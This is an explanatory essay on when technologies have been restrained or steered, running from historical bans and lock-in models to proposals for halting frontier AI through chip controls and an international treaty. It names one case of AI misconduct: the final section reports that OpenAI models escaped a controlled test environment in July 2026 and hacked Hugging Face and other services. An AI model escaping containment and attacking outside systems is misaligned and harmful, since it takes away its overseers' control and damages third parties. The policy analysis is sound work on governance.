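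The American government approved a contract for the new laser on 31 August and reversed its policy the next day, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons*. On 12 October the Pentagon cancelled the weapon, which had been expected to become a $250 million programme (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). The conference in Vienna adopted the ban on 13 October, and it came into force in 1998.

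The ban only forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently. An optional phrase in an earlier draft would have covered production, but the final version omits it. The treaty also allows lasers aimed at optical equipment, even if a soldier is looking through it. Lasers that only dazzle people are legal too, although Drollette (2014) points out that one bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can permanently damage an eye at 50. *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006), a news summary in Physics Today, noted that the treaty had no system for checking compliance. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, later quoted China's official military newspaper as saying that the country had been "updating its home-made blinding laser weapons".

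This is still good evidence against the strong form of the rivalry claim. The United States cancelled a weapon it could build and had already ordered, a few months after a Chinese company began marketing a similar one. But it gave up little. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people, and the army kept its lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

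### Biological weapons

In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons and ended its programme to develop them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, but the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the true cause in 1992.

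The treaty therefore failed to stop the largest programme, and it still has no inspectors like those who enforce the ban on chemical weapons. Sandberg nevertheless thinks that a strong taboo and broad political agreement have reduced the spread of biological weapons, at least for now. The United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for its main rival to do the same, and it did not resume production when it learned that the Soviets had cheated. It could do this partly because it had nuclear weapons, so the case shows restraint over one weapon among rivals who had others.

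### Cloning and recombinant DNA

After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many governments banned cloning to produce a child. Sandberg attributes the success of these bans simply to very low demand. Some work on human cloning continued, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos.

Scientists voluntarily paused some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, even though many of them were eager to proceed. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists agreed to end most of the pause in February 1975 at a meeting in Asilomar, California, which is often described as its start. They decided that most experiments could go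 ahead with safety precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous should wait. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules in 1976.

The pause lasted about seven months for most of the work, and the rules that replaced it steered the technology instead of halting it. The pause's success is evidence that competing scientists can stop for a short time when they expect to resume under reasonable rules, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept a permanent ban.

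### Bans that failed

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption because it worried about crime and national security. Sandberg explains that the controls largely failed because people could easily move algorithms and code across borders, and because trade over the internet was growing. In 1995 supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a printed book, which people abroad could scan back into a computer. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

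To protect its lead in the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. But people regularly smuggled workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s. Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s, when they seemed futile. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who recount this history in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, conclude that Britain failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. They consider this one of the closest precedents for restricting a technology that could multiply economic output, but acknowledge that there are very few.

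Cutting off funding can also fail if researchers have other sources of money. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, which covered most work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders continued to pay for the research, and some states added their own money to keep scientists from moving abroad. By contrast, researchers who wanted to test geoengineering had few alternatives when public agencies turned them down.

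Some bans work for decades in one country but have little effect on the technology itself. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, while people elsewhere continued to make and eat it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, quoted in Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?*, sees such "purposeful self-interested resistance" as a recurring obstacle to technological progress. Public safety was not the main motive for Canada's ban, and we can learn little from such bans about how people would treat a technology they thought could kill them.

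### When does restraint work?

Sandberg draws three conditions from his survey of bans. A ban can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or if its use is obvious. It can also work if few people want the technology, or if a single authority makes and enforces the decision. The table below applies these conditions to the cases above. The answers are judgements, and some are debatable.

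| Case | Large, visible infrastructure? | Little demand? | Single authority? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | States abandoned most programmes, but nine have weapons |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Yes | No | Yes | Halted |
| Solar geoengineering | Partly | Yes, until recently | No | Outdoor experiments delayed |
| Blinding lasers | No | Mostly | No | One major programme cancelled; similar lasers remain |
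| Biological weapons | No | Mostly | No | American programme ended; Soviet programme grew |
| Reproductive cloning | No | Yes | No | No confirmed births |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | Partly | Paused for months, then regulated |
| Encryption | No | No | Only within the US | Controls failed |
| British machinery | Partly | No | Only within Britain | Controls failed |

No case in the table meets all three conditions, so restraint evidently doesn't require all of them. Low demand seems to matter most, since cloning and blinding lasers were restrained even though both are fairly easy to hide. When demand is high, visible infrastructure makes the biggest difference. Governments could restrict the materials and key components of nuclear weapons, and Sandberg adds that political pressure did more than legal rules to limit their spread. In both cases where controls failed outright, one country was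 trying to keep something portable from people abroad who badly wanted it.

Sandberg derived his conditions from several of the cases in the table, so the table is not an independent test of them. The German reactors, British machinery and recombinant DNA were not among his examples, which makes them more informative. The first two fit his account well, but recombinant DNA fits it poorly, since many laboratories wanted the technology and could use it without large or conspicuous equipment. The recombinant DNA pause may have succeeded because it was short, and because the field was small enough for respected scientists and a major public funder to have great influence. Duration should probably count as a separate condition.

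Authorities can enforce a ban without controlling the technology itself. A 2006 American law, for example, barred banks and credit card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. People could still get around the law, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans. Chips could serve as a similar point of control for AI if few enough companies make them.

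Sandberg notes that no ban in his survey was completely effective. He expects someone will eventually develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, regardless of the law. An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile if each additional user does limited harm. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, reducing the number of users from a hundred to five may only delay one.

### Forgotten cases and false ones

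Two selection effects distort any count of restrained technologies. The first makes restraint look rarer than it is. Maas points out that people remember dangerous new weapons and the failures of arms control, but mostly forget proposals that nobody built. Some of these proposals leave no public record. When people hear about an abandoned project, they may assume that it could never have worked, because otherwise its sponsors would have raced to finish it.

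The second effect makes restraint look more common than it is, because people who collect cases of restraint may include technologies that really were unworkable or that few people wanted. Weather weapons are an example. The United States tried seeding clouds during the Vietnam War, and in 1977 states agreed on a treaty against hostile uses of weather modification. Maas lists this as a case in which treaties ended a weapons programme. Sandberg also counts the treaty among the more successful restrictions, but he notes that cloud seeding was limited and unreliable and that nobody has produced militarily useful weather modification since, so the treaty may have prevented very little.

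Restraint is easier to identify when people had already invested in a technology before they stopped. The American laser had been developed and had a production contract, and Germany closed reactors that were generating electricity. In both cases, the technology worked and someone had wanted it enough to spend money on it. Teller's giant bomb existed only as a plan, so it is much harder to know whether restraint, cost or lack of military use was the decisive reason it wasn't built.

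Requiring such evidence would remove many false cases, but it would also exclude cases where scientists decided not to begin, which is the earliest and perhaps most effective kind of restraint. Neither correction produces a success rate, which would also require a count of the technologies that people seriously considered stopping but built anyway. None of the three collections includes that count.

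### Restraints under pressure

Several long-standing restraints on technology have weakened recently, often because somebody has found a new reason to want it. Nuclear power is the clearest example. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes how AI companies, which want between five and fifty gigawatts of additional power by 2028, are pressing for faster nuclear construction. New plants cannot meet that deadline, because a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. The institute, which is critical of the industry, fears that the pressure will undermine safety regulation. Countries are also reversing decisions to abandon nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, although Taiwan closed its last operating reactor in the same month.

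Supersonic passenger flight over land may return as well. The United States banned it in 1973 because of sonic booms, and the ban helped confine Concorde to routes over the ocean. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. Engineers had been working on aircraft whose booms would be quieter on the ground. A ban prompted by a harmful side effect gives developers a reason to remove that effect, and if they succeed, lifting the ban is not necessarily a failure of restraint.

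Private money is making geoengineering harder to restrain. Scientists once restrained the field mainly through journals and public funding, but a company with private investors needs neither. Since 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets has released balloons containing sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. In 2025 another company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particles. Opponents can still stop individual projects. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes how a city council shut down an experiment that sprayed sea-salt mist to reflect sunlight. Some governments have also responded with laws, including Florida, which banned geoengineering in 2025.

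The restraint on heritable gene editing, which changes embryos in ways their descendants can inherit, has failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Many countries prohibit the practice, and American law has much the same effect because it bars the drug regulator from considering applications for trials. In 2025 several professional societies called for a ten-year international moratorium. That year a new American company, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding to investigate whether the procedure could be made safe.

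Mirror life does not yet exist. It would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses, and immune systems might not recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They thought building one would take at least a decade, so few people yet have a product, career or investment to give up.

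## Can a technology be steered if it cannot be prevented?

Scientists saw the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone could build them, which is unusual. More often, people discover what a technology does only after it has spread. Even if a technology is certain to arrive, people may still be able to steer it, but they have to work out which direction is better while they can still change course.

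### The Collingridge dilemma

The British researcher David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car, which engineers could easily have redesigned in 1908, when nobody could predict the air pollution or the lead in petrol. The car is much harder to change now that the harm is plain.

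Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he treated long construction times, large units, high capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure as warning signs. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. A company with many small generators may pay more for each unit of electricity, but it can drop a bad design without losing a large investment.

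Large systems can also make a mistaken forecast look correct. Energy planners who fear a shortage assume that demand will grow, so they build big power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand rises as forecast.

Flexibility costs money, though, and nobody can say how much is worth buying without some idea of how frequent and severe mistakes will be. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, makes this objection and adds that ignorance is rarely total. The electric car of 1990 was a new technology, but people could predict its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly recommends considering separately what people know about a technology and how well they can control it. There may be a period when they have enough knowledge and enough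 control.

Croy advises pursuing several designs while knowledge is scarce, making sure some are easy to correct, and narrowing the choice as evidence comes in. This is more practical than Collingridge's rule because it needs only rough predictions. But it requires the rival designs to survive until the evidence arrives, which doesn't always happen.

### Why early choices last

Collingridge thought that established technologies were hard to change because so many others depended on them. The economist Brian Arthur studied a related cause, increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. Once one side gets ahead by chance, every driver has a reason to join it, and eventually they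 all do, even if the other side would have been better.

Many technologies have increasing returns. Engineers improve a design as they gain experience with it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which becomes more useful to each railway as more connecting lines use it. Other technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power can become more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first.

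In Arthur's model, people replace worn-out equipment one at a time, in random order, with technology A or technology B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose everyone values their favourite 10 units more than the alternative, and each earlier adoption adds 1 unit. At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability each time. Once one technology is more than 10 adoptions ahead, even people who naturally prefer the other choose the leader, so its lead can only grow. With these numbers, a technology reaches that lead after 121 adoptions on average.

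A government that wants to rescue the losing technology must pay more the longer it waits. If technology A is 100 adoptions ahead of technology B, people who prefer B need a subsidy of more than 90 units to choose it, and the subsidy needed rises by 1 unit with every further adoption of A. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that people's expectations about what later adopters will choose can strengthen the effect.

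A simpler model, the Pólya urn, shows how quickly the opportunity to steer can shrink. The urn contains balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same colour. If the balls stand for adoptions of designs A and B, each new adopter picks a design with a probability equal to that design's current share of adoptions.

Suppose A has *a* adoptions and B has *b*, so A's share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Its expected share after the next adoption is:

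*a*/(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) + *b*/(*a* + *b*) × *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1) = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

This equals A's current share. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so A's expected final share always equals its current share. An extra adoption of A therefore makes a large difference at the start and very little later, as these illustrative figures show.

| Adoptions so far (A:B) | A's expected final share after one extra adoption of A | Chance that A then ends with a majority | Extra adoptions needed to raise A's expected share to 67% |
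|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 75% | 1 |
| 10:10 | 52% | 59% | 10 |
| 50:50 | 50.5% | 54% | 50 |

The outcome of early influence is very uncertain. At 1:1, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so a sponsor who pays for one extra adoption of A may still see it fail. At 50:50, A has about a 95% chance of finishing between 40% and 60%, regardless of who sponsors it.

The urn model leaves out much of what matters in a real market. In it, neither design is better, adopters don't look ahead or switch later, no company cuts its price to catch up, and no government intervenes. It also tends towards a lasting split between the designs, whereas in Arthur's model, a random walk, one technology eventually wins every new adopter. Arthur's model is simplified too, since adopters cannot wait for a better version and no company owns either technology. Both models show that small early events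 can settle the outcome under certain conditions, but only historical evidence can show whether this happened in a particular industry.

### Reactors and keyboards

In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that it happened in nuclear power. Most power reactors today are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. These had serious alternatives in the 1950s, when Britain and France were building gas-cooled graphite reactors and Canada was developing a heavy-water design.

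The US Navy needed a compact reactor for its submarines, so it chose a light-water design and paid for much of the early development. When the American government wanted a civilian nuclear plant quickly, it adapted a naval design, and the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, but the sales increased the design's lead. France gave up its own design in favour of light water in 1969.

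Cowan considered light water inferior to some of its rivals as a source of civilian power. That is harder to establish than its head start, because nobody knows how the other designs would have performed with the same money and experience. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada still runs heavy-water reactors. Even so, a few early decisions set the direction of a large industry, and the navy made the most important one in order to power submarines.

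The QWERTY keyboard is a more famous but weaker example of lock-in. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that an inferior layout from the 1870s had become permanent. Typists learned it because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought the machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented an alternative in 1936. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it gained enough speed to cover the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work. IIASA, the research institute that published Arthur's 1983 paper, also presents QWERTY's inferiority as a fact.

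*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, re-examined the evidence and found that the navy had not compared the two groups of typists on equal terms. Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, was the navy's leading expert on such studies and may have run the experiments himself. In a 1956 study for the US government's General Services Administration, ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than typists practising on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused the author of that study of bias too, so the dispute isn't fully settled, but the evidence that QWERTY is much worse for typists is poor.

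Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if another standard were much better, somebody could profit from organising the switch. An employer, for instance, could retrain its typists and keep the extra output. This gives good reason to doubt that markets often get stuck with a product that is much worse for its users. The argument is weaker when a product endangers people other than its users. The neighbours of a power station would benefit from a safer reactor, but they don't buy reactors, so a manufacturer may be unable to recover the cost of switching.

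### Differential technology development

People can also try to steer the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg cites the followers of Mo Zi, an ancient Chinese philosopher, as an early example. They developed defensive warfare and taught it to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

Bostrom gave the idea its modern name, differential technological development, in 2002. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes his definition: "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". Bostrom particularly meant beneficial technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, later concentrated on how technologies affect each other's risks, and proposed changing their relative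 timing. The peer-reviewed version is *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Their approach is easier to apply than Bostrom's because a funder can assess how a technology affects one risk without judging whether it is good or bad overall. They divide helpful technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies.

Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks designed to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, took years to introduce them properly and may have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features often fail if engineers add them late.

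Defensive technologies reduce the danger another technology poses without changing that technology. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that people now rely on, so researchers have developed encryption meant to withstand one. Organisations can adopt it before such a computer exists.

Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces fossil fuels. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would cut the price by 89%. Increasing returns can therefore help people who want to steer, because buying a safer technology while it is still expensive makes it cheaper for later buyers.

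Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because researchers welcome new funding and fight cuts. *Differential technological development*, a short introduction to the subject, quotes Bostrom's observation that scientists often call cutting a field's funding futile because somebody elsewhere will do the work, but almost never use this argument against an increase. This is inconsistent because, if other funders fully made up for every cut, they could also cancel out much of an increase by spending less.

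The unilateralist's curse works in favour of protective projects, because when there are many independent funders, one with good judgement may be enough to start a project. In the same illustrative model as before, but with a project whose true value is +1, a single funder would wrongly reject the project 16% of the time, while four independent funders would all reject it less than 0.1% of the time.

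Even a funded project may move slowly. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought its goal forward by a decade or more. But both took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget while it was competing with a rival, and few protective technologies will attract that much money. He expects extra funding to help most in neglected fields and where engineers can improve something that already works.

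### Which technologies are protective?

Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies reduce risk. A shield against nuclear missiles seems defensive, but critics of the American plan for one in the 1980s said it would make a first strike more tempting, because the attacker would have less to fear from retaliation. Some people regard geoengineering as protection against climate change, while Bostrom has used it as an example of a technology to avoid. Vaccines protect people, but an army could vaccinate its soldiers before releasing a disease. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, but Nielsen suspects few people would now count that as differential technology development.

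Experts also miss dangers in their own field. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret. American engineers translated it and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

Sandberg thinks a technology's risks are easier to foresee if they come from one of its defining features, if it improves gradually, or if it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. For example, physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so they could tell long before the first bomb that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones.

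The contested examples, such as a missile shield or a vaccine in wartime, become dangerous because of how their owner or an enemy behaves once they exist. New encryption, by contrast, protects a message regardless of what an attacker thinks of it. Funders can be more confident about a technology that acts directly on the hazard. For other technologies, Nielsen recommends repeated assessments by independent people with different views. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell a funder what to decide when the money is due.

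Work that makes a technology safer can also bring its dangers sooner. Nielsen, like many others, argues that some AI safety research has plausibly hastened the arrival of superintelligence. Making an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it safer to use but also easier to sell, and the extra revenue can pay for a more powerful system. AI companies often say that they must build better systems to learn how to make them safe. Nielsen accepts this, but thinks this approach will also lead to much more capable systems that nobody has made safe.

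Protective research varies in how much it also helps people who want to build the dangerous technology. If companies that make DNA to order got better at spotting requests for dangerous sequences, for example, this would give little help to anyone trying to design a pathogen. Before paying for protective research, a funder can ask how much it would help someone who wanted only the dangerous technology. The more it would help that person, the larger the safety benefit needed to justify it.

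Nielsen also disagrees with the premise of Bostrom's approach. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably cannot be prevented, so people should concentrate on when technologies arrive and in what order. Nielsen replies that a technology's commercial potential is not fixed. He thinks that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop, even without a direct ban. Objecting that those technologies therefore had no great commercial potential would concede his point, because the public helped determine what they were worth.

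Public choices matter most where buyers don't bear the risk themselves. Airline passengers do bear it, and they would not fly in dangerous aircraft, so manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones after three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. Nielsen notes that markets do much less to prevent harm that is slow, hard to measure or spread across many people.

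Refrigerators have posed both types of risk. Early models used poisonous ammonia, so customers had good reason to welcome chlorofluorocarbons as a safer substitute. These chemicals later turned out to damage the ozone layer, which no individual buyer could protect by choosing a different refrigerator. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict them, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to develop and sell replacements. Sandberg and his co-authors therefore treat differential technology development as an aid to wider regulation, not a substitute for it.

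## Could governments or companies halt or slow frontier AI?

Frontier AI meets only one of Sandberg's three conditions for a workable ban. Training the most capable models takes large, expensive and visible infrastructure, but demand for frontier AI is enormous and no single authority governs the companies and countries that build it. In 2026 companies halted parts of this work themselves, for days or weeks at a time. A longer halt would require government action, and the most detailed plan for one relies on controlling computer chips.

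### Why chips matter most

Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), linked together in a data centre. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of companies supply the specialised memory and the machines that print the circuits. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards AI as a serious threat to human survival. He doubts that anyone will soon make such chips without huge factories, because new manufacturing processes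 have historically taken decades to mature.

The algorithms are already public, as William Dally of Nvidia told the Senate, but nobody can use them to train a frontier model without the chips.

A halt is far more feasible before somebody trains a dangerous model than afterwards, because control becomes much harder once the model exists. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. The files for the largest openly available models take up about 1 terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive, and people can copy them as easily as the encryption code that spread despite American export controls in the 1990s.

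The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report from the American public broadcaster VOA, describes the aim as keeping a technological advantage. Washington is using the restrictions to slow China while American companies continue developing AI.

### A proposed agreement

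In November 2025 four MIRI researchers, including Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would use controls on AI chips to halt progress worldwide towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely. The researchers say this could take decades. They think a halt would be justified without certainty of disaster, even if the chance of human extinction were only 10%.

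The United States and China would lead the agreement, since most frontier development takes place there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The rules for a new model would depend on its training compute.

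| Training compute (number of calculations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is below the amount of compute used to train some models released in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would require.

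Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each H100 completes roughly 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would pass the lower limit in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval process fairly easily, but not the prohibition.

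Governments would first have to find the chips that companies have already sold, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Voluntary registration would not be enough, because each side would suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspectors would then check whether the chips in monitored facilities were training new models or only running existing ones, which would probably require continuous physical access at first. Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later do some of this checking, but they are still in early development.

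The most controversial part of the plan restricts research. A compute limit becomes less effective if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. The agreement would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines monitoring, while allowing work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would monitor them mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

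Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions. If those failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a project. Barnett says that in extreme cases this might mean military force.

The MIRI plan does more to guard against cheating than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those treaties let both sides keep large arsenals, while the MIRI plan would require rivals to give up, possibly for decades, something each hopes to build first.

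Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to adopt the plan. They also warn that if the chips survive, a country that left the agreement could start a large training run quickly. If members had dismantled the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI in the meantime.

### How long would a compute limit last?

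Suppose training a dangerous model takes *M* times as much compute as the rules permit, and better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by *r* every year. After *t* years, training that model takes *M*/*rᵗ* times the permitted compute. The limit stops working when this ratio reaches 1, after log *M* / log *r* years.

| Compute needed for dangerous training | Margin lasts, if efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Margin lasts, if efficiency improves 60-fold a year |
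|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times the limit | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 times the limit | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |

The margins in the first column are illustrative. The two rates are the ends of the range that Barnett reports from published estimates, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025). Scher and colleagues attribute the 3-fold rate to Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated it from past trends.

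Tightening the limit adds little time. If governments made it ten times stricter, the margin would last about two years longer at the slower rate of improvement and seven months longer at the faster one. Slowing the research helps much more, which is the best argument for restricting it, though the plan's proponents like that part least. If restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, a 1,000-fold margin would last 17 years instead of 6.3.

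Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would use up 1.8 years of the margin at once, even at the slower rate.

Past rates of progress may be a poor guide to progress under an agreement. Researchers achieved those rates while free to test ideas in large experiments, so a compute limit would probably slow progress. AI systems that carry out research could speed it up.

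Treaties can take much longer than these margins last. The ban on blinding lasers took 22 years from first proposal to adoption. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar complaint about the slowness of political institutions in general in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

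### Losing the ability to stop

Barnett's paper is about governments that don't want to halt AI now but might later. He lists 15 developments that would make a later halt harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Developers evade the monitoring of chips |
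| **Compute limits** | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Training spread across many small clusters; failure of limits on research | |
| **Dangerous models** | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive without human help | | |
| **Politics** | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

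All five developments in the first column involve knowledge or software. A government can reverse a decision about inspections, but it cannot make researchers forget a better training method. It also cannot prove that a company has deleted a model, because developers routinely make many copies during training. Even if the company destroyed them all, other countries might assume that a secret copy remained.

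The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he describes no method for reaching them. His table rates losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse, which seems to conflict with his statement in the text that a wide spread of chips might be effectively irreversible. His paper also builds on the earlier MIRI plan, which he helped to write, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

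He argues for acting early on the grounds that nobody will recognise the point of no return. Researchers cannot predict what a model will be able to do, or say how many untracked chips are too many. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. Even a model that seems harmless to the public could qualify if it speeds up AI research enough.

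Automated research would also weaken any plan that depends on interviewing a few thousand scientists. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents, and the top tenth by usage were each using at least $7,000. These sums reflect how much the researchers relied on agents, but don't show how much research the agents could do unaided. OpenAI, which published the figures in September, thinks the law should require companies to report their progress towards AI that improves itself.

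The MIRI plan lets people keep using existing models because it assumes they are not catastrophically dangerous. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This doesn't establish that Astra meets Barnett's definition. But if a government concluded that it did, the government would have to control who could run the model as well as limit training.

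Barnett recommends measures that would cost relatively little now. Governments could record where chips are, require new chips to confirm their location, keep the supply chain narrow and make companies report dangerous capabilities. Most of this would be just as useful for slowing or steering AI as for halting it, because a government that wants companies to train models more safely also has to know what they are training. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to track but has the obvious drawback of giving those companies more control over everyone else.

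### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters whenever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume.

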